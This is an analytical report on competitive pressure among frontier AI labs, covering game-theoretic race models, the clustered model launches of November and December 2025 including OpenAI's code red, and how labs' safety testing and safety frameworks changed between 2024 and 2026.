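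In Ding's model, a lab has proof of a dangerous capability and decides whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders prepare, but a rival can infer from it that the lab may be ahead, and may then bring forward its next training run. Advanced labs have more to lose from this, so they keep quiet more often. The rival knows this, so it discounts the warnings it hears.

Ding's numerical example starts with a rival that speeds up if it thinks the chance that the lab is advanced is at least 60%. Among labs with a dangerous finding, 70% are advanced. What happens next depends on how much a lab gains from warning, which may include a subsidy from a government:

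| | Gain from warning: 4 | Gain from warning: 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that warn | 18% | 33% |
| Other labs that warn | 28% | 50% |
| Warnings after which the rival speeds up | 61% | 100% |
| Change in the chance of an accident | −0.024 points | +0.077 points |

The larger gain brings more warnings but also makes an accident more likely, because the rival now speeds up after every warning. A lab that warns only to prevent an accident avoids this problem. It bears the drawbacks of warning itself, so it warns only when the protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. Publicity and subsidies weaken this safeguard by giving the lab other reasons to warn.

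In the example, a confidential channel to defenders works better, even though it reaches fewer of them. When the gain is 4, adding this channel cuts the share of public warnings that provoke the rival from 61% to 8% and lowers the chance of an accident by 0.159 points, over six times as much as before.

These values are invented, so only the directions matter. Ding gives one real example of a lab responding to news of a rival's progress. OpenAI reported that it began working specifically on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. But starting work on one mathematical problem is much easier than starting a training run.

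### When rivals slow down together

A single choice of s leaves out how labs respond to one another over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

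The outcome depends on how the disaster rate λ compares with two thresholds:

| Disaster rate | Outcome |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | The firms can't sustain joint pacing |
| λ between the thresholds | Either racing or pacing can sustain itself |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing can sustain itself, and racing can't |

Racing adds 1 − g to the speed, and when both firms advance together their profits grow at α − β. If that extra growth exceeds the disaster rate, racing is more profitable than pacing even for the two firms jointly. The upper threshold exceeds this one because a firm that slows down alone also loses ground to its rival. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Both rise with α, so firms whose profits grow very quickly will accept a lot of risk before slowing down becomes more profitable. The firms in the model count only their own losses from a disaster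 and would slow down sooner if they also counted everyone else's.

In the middle range between the thresholds, each firm does what it expects the other to do. Both would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve that alone. An agreement can hold if each firm paces until it sees the other start racing, then races forever. This requires each firm to detect the other's switch in time. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed and internal models run two months ahead of public ones, a firm that cheats gains a month's lead before its rival finds out. In the middle range, firms stop pacing once this delay gets too long. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab and can report on its unreleased models.

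Better monitoring doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, firms decide when to stop development for good, and each suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. With little trust, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop early or race to the end. In that case, detecting somewhat faster that the other firm has stopped can make early stopping harder to sustain, because each firm prefers to wait for the other to stop first. Very fast detection makes early stopping possible again.

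In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and they devote a larger share to speed when there are more firms. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This would explain how a chief executive can sincerely warn about AI while spending billions to build it, though less flattering explanations also fit.

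The model also gives some support to what Amodei calls a "race to the top". If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, because they need less speed to keep up. A promise the firm could easily drop wouldn't have this effect.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits a lab's incentive to rush into three parts: impatience for profit, harm that the lab causes but doesn't bear, and the contest with rivals. A lab without competitors would still want its revenue soon, so a rushed launch isn't proof of a race.

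### When regulating a race helps

Regulation can help when firms would all prefer to go slower, but *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) finds that it does so only within a certain range of risk. In the paper's model, unsafe teams work v times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability p. The simplest version is a short race in which the final prize matters far more than any income along the way.

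Two safe teams split the prize. Two unsafe teams also split it, v times sooner, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − p. The teams are therefore better off all being safe than all being unsafe when v(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/v. They may still choose to be unsafe, because an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If a team is equally likely to meet either type, its average share before accounting for speed and risk is three quarters if it is unsafe and one quarter if it is safe. Safety then spreads only if 3v(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/(3v).

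For v = 1.5, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, all teams would gain from safety but choose to be unsafe, so regulation helps. Above 78%, teams choose safety without regulation. Below 33%, they do better by taking the risk, so regulation only makes them worse off. In a very long race, the final prize matters less and safe teams usually do well without regulation.

Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average payoff of the teams. Because this leaves out everyone outside the race, a 30% risk of disaster can count as acceptable. The lower threshold is therefore a poor guide for a government whose citizens would share the damage. The upper threshold is more useful because it shows that even a very large risk to the developers themselves may not make them careful.

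Regulators seldom know how high the risk (p) is, so a rule that works at every level of risk is attractive. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that punishing all unsafe conduct suppresses useful innovation when the risk is low. Punishing only teams that break a voluntary safety commitment avoids this problem and still greatly reduces unsafe conduct when the risk is intermediate. The safety frameworks that labs publish are roughly this kind of commitment, but most of the penalties for breaking them are missing.

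### Why a careful lab might win

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, starts from the observation that companies in most industries don't race to the bottom on safety, even where speed is profitable. A drug company would benefit from reaching the market a year earlier, but regulators can refuse approval, patients can sue and doctors can prescribe something else. An AI lab sells to the same customers year after year, so a model that leaks data or deletes files costs it future sales. Its staff and investors also care about how its products affect people.

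Being first may also be worth less than the models assume. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and they know more about what customers want and what the law will require. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), firms may release too late because each waits to learn from the others' experience. AI development may also be a continuing contest with no finish line. If so, a company that loses its lead this month can regain it next quarter, and has little reason to risk everything on one launch. Short leads and slow purchasing by large companies are consistent with this.

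This is a strong argument against the simple model, but it works better for some harms than for others. Customers notice when a coding assistant breaks their software, but they can't judge whether a lab properly tested if its model would help someone make biological weapons. Most victims of such a failure would never have bought anything from the lab. Courts also can't collect more than a company owns, so liability is weakest for the largest disasters. Askell and colleagues conclude that existing incentives may be too weak for AI. Labs that are close together have reason to hurry even in a race without a finish line.

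"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" identifies five conditions that make cooperation more likely: developers trust one another, gain a lot if all cooperate, lose little if a rival cheats, gain little from cheating themselves, and suffer badly if everyone cheats. Frontier labs may meet the last condition, but they have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing and would lose a great deal if a rival cheated. Labs can cooperate on safety while still competing on price and quality.

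### When people call it a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warn that talking about a race is risky even without an actual race, because it can encourage developers to cut corners and raise the chance of conflict. The models show how this could happen. Enmity (e) is partly a belief about what a rival would do if it won. If speeches and advertisements persuade a leader with D = 0.2, and its rival, that e is 1 instead of 0.5, safety falls from 0.4 to 0.2, although nobody's technology has changed. Between Fudenberg and Koh's two thresholds, a side that expects the other to race does best by racing too.

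Some people who use this language profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. This financial interest is a reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false.

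The fact that companies are rushing does not prove that rushing is good for them. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares that inference to seeing chess champions play aggressively and concluding that they must be in a tournament. It argues that whether companies are in a race depends on the prizes, and that going fast may be a bad idea even for a selfish player. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly disputes the usual comparison of countries' choices to a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. It argues that racing has large risks of its own and makes the other side more likely to race.

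This criticism is most persuasive when applied to governments, whose view of a rival depends heavily on what others tell them. Labs have a more direct reason to hurry, because companies like OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers whether or not anyone calls it a race.

### Four predictions

The models disagree about a lot, but together with the objections they give four predictions that events since 2024 can test.

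1. Safety testing gets shorter when the leading labs are close together, and a lab with a clear lead spends part of it on caution. If labs test for just as long in a close contest, the relation s = D/e is a poor description of them.
2. Labs under pressure first cut the safety work that customers can't see, such as tests for rare catastrophes, and protect reliability and security. If the hidden work holds up equally well, reputation and the convictions of staff matter more than the pessimistic models allow.
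3. Rivals match restraint only when they can check it. A pause that outsiders can't verify should leave other labs' schedules unchanged. If rivals slow down anyway, the "race to the top" has better support than theory gives it.
4. News of progress speeds up rivals that are close enough to catch up, even when it comes as a safety warning or as a technical disclosure like the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published. A launch soon after the news isn't sufficient evidence, because the rival may have planned it months before. Ding recommends comparing a rival's actions with its earlier schedule, and not counting wider access for defenders as an attempt to catch up.

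## Gemini 3 and the rival launches of November and December 2025

In late 2025, xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each launched a new leading model within 25 days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal emergency partway through. The timing fits the race models' prediction that labs speed up on news of a rival's progress, though competition could have changed only the last few weeks of work, because the other labs' models were probably finished, or close to it, when Google launched Gemini 3.

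### The launches

xAI went first. From November 1 to 14 it quietly gave preliminary builds of its new model to a growing share of its users, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), and it announced the model on November 17. Its main claim was first place on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Grok 4.1 scored 1483, which xAI called "a commanding margin" of 31 points over any other company's best model.

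Google took first place the next day, when it launched Gemini 3 Pro with a score of 1501. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) also claimed records in mathematics and factual accuracy, and called the model the world's best at understanding images and video alongside text. On a scale like LMArena's, a model that leads another by d points wins a head-to-head vote with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). xAI's 31-point lead therefore meant winning about 54% of votes against the runner-up, and Google's 18-point lead over Grok 4.1 meant winning about 53%.

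On November 19 OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, and on November 24 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) counted three changes in the "state of the art" within seven days. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* claimed the model was the best at coding, using computers and working as an agent. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025) saw the launch as an attempt to win back the lead in programming and noted that the model was much cheaper than the previous Opus.

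OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on December 11. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), the company claimed records on many benchmarks, but the only other models whose scores it listed were its own earlier ones. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, gives rivals' scores on GDPval, OpenAI's own test, in which experts compare a model's work with a professional's. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional 70.9% of the time, against 59.6% for Opus 4.5 and 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. The scores that Google and OpenAI published for their own models show a closer contest:

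| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.9% | 92.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 37.5% | 34.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 76.2% | 80.0% |
| Video-MMMU (understanding video) | 87.6% | 85.9% |

The two companies may have used different settings, so the smaller gaps mean little. The models also scored close together on outside tests. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro tied at 62 on an independent coding index, with Opus 4.5 at 60. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* gives Opus 4.5 a score of 152 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), one point behind Gemini 3 Pro. Because the models were so close, each company could find a test on which its model came first.

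### OpenAI's code red

On Monday, December 1, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red" over ChatGPT, according to press reports. The news site The Information reported the memo first and quoted Altman as writing "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). An earlier memo had warned staff to expect "rough vibes" because of Google. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Altman wanted a "surge" of work on ChatGPT (*OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025).

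The memo prioritized the chatbot's speed, reliability and personalization, according to a Wall Street Journal report that AP relayed. To free up people and computing, OpenAI postponed advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that OpenAI also paused side projects, such as the video generator Sora, for eight weeks. Several of the postponed projects were supposed to bring in money, and Fortune (2025) describes them as part of OpenAI's plan to break even by 2030.

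The code red may have slowed some frontier research. Keegan relays in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* that Altman told teams to pause work on artificial general intelligence, OpenAI's long-term goal, in favour of ChatGPT. It isn't clear what the pause covered, and OpenAI almost certainly kept developing models. But a lab competing for users can end up putting less into building the strongest model, and most formal models of AI races treat these two competitions as one.

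OpenAI's executives later confirmed the outline on the record. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, told reporters that the company had put more resources into ChatGPT and used the code red to decide what could wait. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that OpenAI had declared code reds before when it wanted everyone working on one problem. Altman soon said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared and that he expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.

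Google had declared its own code red three years earlier, after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, and the company had a chatbot of its own. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the chatbot had still had too many problems to release, but that Google would probably have launched it a few months later if OpenAI hadn't moved first. By Goldman's account, Google released the first Gemini model in December 2023, users soon found it producing historically inaccurate pictures, and Google's AI search summaries told people to eat glue. OpenAI was in a much better position in 2025 than Google had been. It had 800 million weekly users and a new model almost ready, and mostly needed to decide which projects to postpone.

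### Was GPT-5.2's date moved?

The Verge (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI planned to launch GPT-5.2 on December 9. According to a summary of that report in BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week*, OpenAI had intended to launch later in December but moved the launch up because of pressure from competitors. The model came out on December 11. According to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, some employees had reportedly asked for a delay to improve it.

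OpenAI's executives disputed this reading. They told Axios (*OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*, 2025) and other outlets that it would be wrong to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3, because OpenAI had been working on it for many months and develops several releases at once. Simo said the code red helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular".

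Simo is probably right about the code red. In his memo, Altman had already promised a new reasoning model, presumably GPT-5.2, for the following week, so OpenAI had chosen the week by the time it declared the code red. But Google had launched Gemini 3 thirteen days before the memo, and OpenAI could have brought the release forward in between. The release dates 9to5Mac gives fit that explanation, since OpenAI took 97 days to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and only 29 to go from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. This evidence is weak, because a company that develops several releases in parallel will sometimes finish two close together.

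If The Verge's sources were right that the launch was planned for "later in December", releasing on December 11 moved it forward by only 20 days at most. At its usual pace, the frontier gains about one point on the ECI in that time.

### What the training times allow

Training takes too long for any of these models to have been started in response to Gemini 3. The official identifier for Opus 4.5 includes the date November 1, 2025, 17 days before Google's launch, and xAI's users were already talking to preliminary builds of Grok 4.1 on November 1. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a day after Gemini 3, so it could have written the announcement in response but not trained the model.

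GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3. Even a fast pretraining run on 100,000 H100s would take 29 days, not counting reinforcement learning or testing. OpenAI said that outside customers, including Shopify and Zoom, had tested GPT-5.2 for "several weeks" before the launch. Kahn infers that the model was complete before the code red. If the customers tested it for three weeks, they started on November 20, two days after Gemini 3 came out.

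Willison (2025) notes in *GPT-5.2* that the model's knowledge ends on August 31, 2025, whereas that of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 ended on September 30, 2024. If pretraining began on September 1, 2025, OpenAI had 78 days before Gemini 3 appeared, enough for a run of ordinary length. OpenAI may instead have trained an older base model further on recent text, which would have taken less time. In either case, OpenAI could have finished the main work before Google's launch.

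Google seems to have released Gemini 3 when the model was ready. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's technology chief, told Semafor (*Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3*) that the model and product teams worked so closely that they were ready to release together when development ended. Google put Gemini 3 into its search engine on the first day, which takes preparation. xAI had more freedom over its date because its model was already in use. It may have heard that Google was about to launch and hurried to launch first, but launching one day earlier doesn't prove that.

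In the days after a rival's launch, a company can still change its model's price, its publicity and when it stops improving the model. Anthropic evidently revised its publicity. Its November 24 announcement listed Gemini 3 among the competing models, and Anthropic had rerun a test of command-line work on improved infrastructure, which raised Gemini 3's score from Google's reported 54.2% to 56.7%. Anthropic also cut its price, though it is unclear whether Google's launch prompted that. OpenAI priced GPT-5.2 40% higher than GPT-5.1, which was strange for a company eager to win back customers, though it said the model still cost less than other frontier models.

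### OpenAI's trouble with pretraining

The code red was about users, but Gemini 3 also raised the question of whether OpenAI had fallen behind in pretraining. At the launch, Google credited part of the model's improvement to pretraining, and some people speculated that this progress had surprised OpenAI.

The best-known claim about OpenAI's difficulties appeared ten days later, in an article on Google's AI chips for the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *TPUv7*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the last new frontier model for which OpenAI had finished a successful full-scale pretraining run "that was broadly deployed". A forum exchange between brokencode and super256 quotes the sentence in full. OpenAI did complete a very large pretraining run after GPT-4o, for GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. The claim therefore holds only if GPT-4.5 doesn't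 count as successful or as broadly deployed.

The old knowledge cutoff of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 is consistent with SemiAnalysis's claim but doesn't confirm it. Many people took the cutoff as a sign that OpenAI was still using an old base model. As brokencode pointed out, though, the cutoff shows the age of the data, and a lab can train new models on the same data.

OpenAI may also have lacked the chips for a larger run. In June 2025, Dylan Patel, who co-wrote the SemiAnalysis article, said that the GPT-4.5 run had used all the capacity of OpenAI's available cluster. According to TBPN Digest's summary, *Dylan Patel breaks down OpenAI's compute ceiling, China's robotics dominance* (2025), OpenAI couldn't pretrain anything bigger until its Stargate data center in Texas opened later that year. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the same limit across the industry.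 Companies didn't have enough computing power, or enough of it in one place, to scale up pretraining while also running experiments and serving users. Reinforcement learning was also a cheaper way to improve a model at the time. A company in that position could go a long time without a big new base model even if every run it started went well.

There is less on-the-record evidence, but it agrees with the reports. At the launch of GPT-5.2, Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice president for training research, said the company had improved its pretraining but declined to explain how. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* quotes Altman telling TIME in August 2026 that OpenAI had made missteps in its products and that "specifically on pretraining in research, we fell behind where we wanted to be". The loss figures OpenAI published that November also show little improvement in its base models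 up to GPT-5.2.

Altman's admission establishes that OpenAI fell behind its own plans, but not why. Nothing OpenAI has said on the record shows a string of failed training runs. A shortage of chips, combined with a bet on reinforcement learning, explains most of what outsiders can see. The cause matters for judging the race, because a lab that can't make large runs work needs to fix its methods, while one that has postponed them can catch up once a new data center opens.

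GPT-5.2 came out too early to reflect any change Gemini 3 made to OpenAI's pretraining plans. Such a change would have required a new run and months of further training, so the results would have appeared well into 2026.

### Safety testing in those weeks

None of the four companies said in its launch announcement how long its safety tests took. If November 1 is when Anthropic finished the final version of Opus 4.5, it had at most 23 days to test that version before release. Anthropic had also tested earlier snapshots, and the alignment results in its announcement come from one of them. Anthropic says the system card also covers the final version, which showed a very similar pattern. In the card, Anthropic described Opus 4.5 as its most robustly aligned model, and the company suspected that it was the best-aligned frontier model from any developer.

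Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on November 18 but held back the model's strongest form, a longer-reasoning mode called Deep Think, from subscribers for some weeks to allow more safety evaluation. Deep Think had scored 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, so releasing it sooner would have extended Google's lead. This fits the prediction that a lab in front gives up part of its lead to be more cautious. The delay did little to weaken Google's position, though, because Gemini 3 Pro was already at the top of the leaderboard. Google said the model had gone through its most comprehensive safety evaluations so far, with early access for the UK AI Security Institute and independent assessments by Apollo Research and others.

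OpenAI's announcement concentrated on harm to ChatGPT users. It gave six scores for how GPT-5.2's two main versions handle mental distress, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot, and five of the six had improved since the previous models. OpenAI had an urgent reason to work on this, because several families were suing it over suicides, and a new lawsuit over a murder-suicide came on launch day. Despite the competition, OpenAI improved safety where failures were visible and expensive. The announcement left out tests for rarer dangers such as biological weapons and referred readers to the system card for more detail.

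xAI did report such tests. Its filters missed 0.00% of requests for restricted chemical knowledge and 0.03% of those for restricted biological knowledge, according to VentureBeat. These are impressive figures, though a filter that catches nearly every request on a test can still miss one that an attacker words differently. xAI's order of work is more worrying. It released the model card with the announcement on November 17, and by then members of the public had been using preliminary builds for up to sixteen days.

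## Safety testing and safety commitments under competition, 2024 to 2026

The best evidence that competition affects safety work comes from the labs' own policies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all written that some of their safeguards may depend on what rivals do, and in February 2026 Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause. The evidence about testing is weaker, because most of it comes from unnamed testers and employees. It shows more clearly that testing got shorter than why it did.

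### The first Claude and GPT-4o

Anthropic had the first version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, but held it back for roughly six months. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said the company wasn't sure how safe such a new technology was, or whether it wanted to be the one that started a race. Amodei thinks the delay had real commercial consequences. The race began anyway when OpenAI launched ChatGPT and Google hurried to respond.

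Amodei is an interested party, and he told this favorable story years later, when an interviewer asked how Anthropic would answer a cynic who called its mission marketing. The delay also doesn't show whether rivals copy restraint. Anthropic hadn't announced the model, so other labs had no example to follow.

OpenAI kept to its launch date for GPT-4o and compressed the safety tests. It launched the model on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for its staff but that it hadn't cut corners. A member of the team that ran the tests confirmed that they took one week and said that was long enough. OpenAI published the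 model's system card in August, three months after the launch.

This is fairly good evidence that a deadline shortened the testing, since someone on OpenAI's side confirmed the main fact. It is weaker evidence that Google caused the deadline. Launching a day before Google's conference looks deliberate, but OpenAI would have had some launch date anyway.

### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The report also said that testers sometimes had less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

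Part of the drop in testing time is reasonable, because by 2025 OpenAI was releasing models much more often, and many were updates to a base model it had already tested. But more frequent releases alone can't explain a cut this large. If OpenAI had kept 26 weeks of testing a year and divided them among four major launches, each model would still have had six and a half weeks.

OpenAI's other explanation is automation. When journalists asked about the Financial Times report, a spokesperson pointed them to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a revised safety framework published days later. In it, OpenAI wrote that new reasoning methods let it improve models with less training, so it released them more often and needed tests that could keep up. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. Slower work, such as laboratory studies and human experts' attempts to get dangerous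 help from the model, happens only if OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group asks for it.

A week of automated tests may cover more than a month of manual work. But OpenAI describes these tests as proxies for dangerous capabilities, and it uses slower studies to check that the proxies work. A company in a hurry has a reason to skip that check, particularly since most customers would never notice.

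A lab may test less often for reasons other than carelessness. Anthropic's policy once required a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. In October 2024 the company extended this to six months, saying the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations. The number of days or tests is therefore only a rough measure of how well a lab has checked a model.

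The testers' account and OpenAI's are compatible, because reinforcement learning made frequent launches possible and competition pressured OpenAI to keep making them. The reports are decent evidence that testers got less time, since several people described the same change and OpenAI defended its new methods instead of denying it. They don't show how much of the change OpenAI would have made without close competition from Google, Meta and xAI.

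### Late and missing documents

On April 14, 2025, the day before it published the new framework, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions* describes the criticism that followed. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so didn't need its own system card. The framework partly supports this, since it covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release but covers minor updates only if their capabilities rise by an unexpectedly large amount. However, the Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases, so OpenAI itself decided whether GPT-4.1 was exempt. In May, OpenAI opened a web page with safety scores for its models.

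Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 but did not publish the first model card until about three weeks later, after complaints. It had described the release as experimental, but that label made little difference to the risk because members of the public were already using the model.

A missing document doesn't prove that a lab skipped the tests, and writing up finished results takes little time compared with training a model. If rivalry alone explained the delays, they should have been worse in November and December 2025, when launches were clustered. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had system or model cards ready for their launch announcements that autumn. Public criticism and new transparency laws may have mattered more by then. The spring episodes are therefore much better evidence of weak habits than of the effects of competition.

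### OpenAI's promises about rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it worried about a late race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

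In the simple race models, a promise like this would help a great deal, because a team that doesn't mind losing has no reason to cut corners. In practice, OpenAI can avoid acting on it by deciding that a rival isn't value-aligned or that its chances of success are below 50%. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and names nobody else who could decide that the promise applies. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough, so the two companies would be unlikely to agree on which of them the promise favored.

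OpenAI's chief executive didn't repeat the pledge in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement of the company's principles. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. Such cooperation would be valuable, but he only predicts it, and doesn't commit OpenAI to giving up a race it might win. He also promises to explain when and why OpenAI's principles change, but doesn't mention the older pledge.

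The April 2025 framework moved in the other direction, allowing OpenAI to lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival. OpenAI announced the provision in plain words: if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Under the framework, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then require less of its own models in the same area of risk if it meets these conditions:

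- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

There is a reasonable argument for such a provision. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI's refusal to give the same help would barely hinder attackers, while inconveniencing honest users and hurting OpenAI's business.

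The condition about overall risk gets easier to meet as that risk rises. The first unprotected model does most of the damage and each later one adds little, so several labs could weaken their safeguards in turn and each correctly call its own contribution small. The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but the least careful developer sets that limit. A lab with excellent safeguards could drop most of them and still be more protective than a rival that had none.

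OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the provision. Whenever its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning similar models from other companies. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce publicly when this affects an ordinary decision.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the competitor provision, including from Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks. It also reported that OpenAI no longer required tests of whether its models could spread disinformation. OpenAI said it dropped the requirement because persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nothing in that decision suggests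 it was a response to a rival. A post titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects more broadly that the text is too vague about how sure OpenAI must be and so "isn't much of a commitment".

### Google DeepMind's wording

Google DeepMind (2025) took a similar position on security when it updated its framework in February 2025, calling the protection of models from theft a "collective-action problem". A thief who can't steal one lab's model may steal an equally capable one from another lab, so expensive security at a single company does little to protect everyone else. In the framework itself, Google DeepMind wrote that its recommended security levels would be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applied them. It also warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

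Google removed that warning from the next version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in September 2025, but kept the milder statement that some safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organizations provided similar protection. Google could use this statement to argue for doing less if others do less, though it doesn't say there that it will.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) allows Google to consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. Under the framework, for example, the risk that Google's own release adds "is likely low" if similarly capable models have few safeguards. Google may also accept weaker security than it recommends for a model if that security matches what others apply to comparable models.

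Google's version is looser than OpenAI's because Google doesn't promise to announce that it has relied on a rival's conduct or to stay safer than that rival. Fewer people probably noticed Google's version, since *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, says it was the first version of the framework to come without a press release.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

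Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability and listed the safeguards required at each one. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if a model reaches a level before the safeguards are ready.

Anthropic's promise always had an exception based on rivals' behavior. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how that exception broadened. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading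 the US government to act.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026, and no longer contains the promise. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic keeps its existing protections against models helping with chemical and biological weapons. Many of the stronger safeguards for future models, including security good enough to stop theft by hostile states, are now recommendations.

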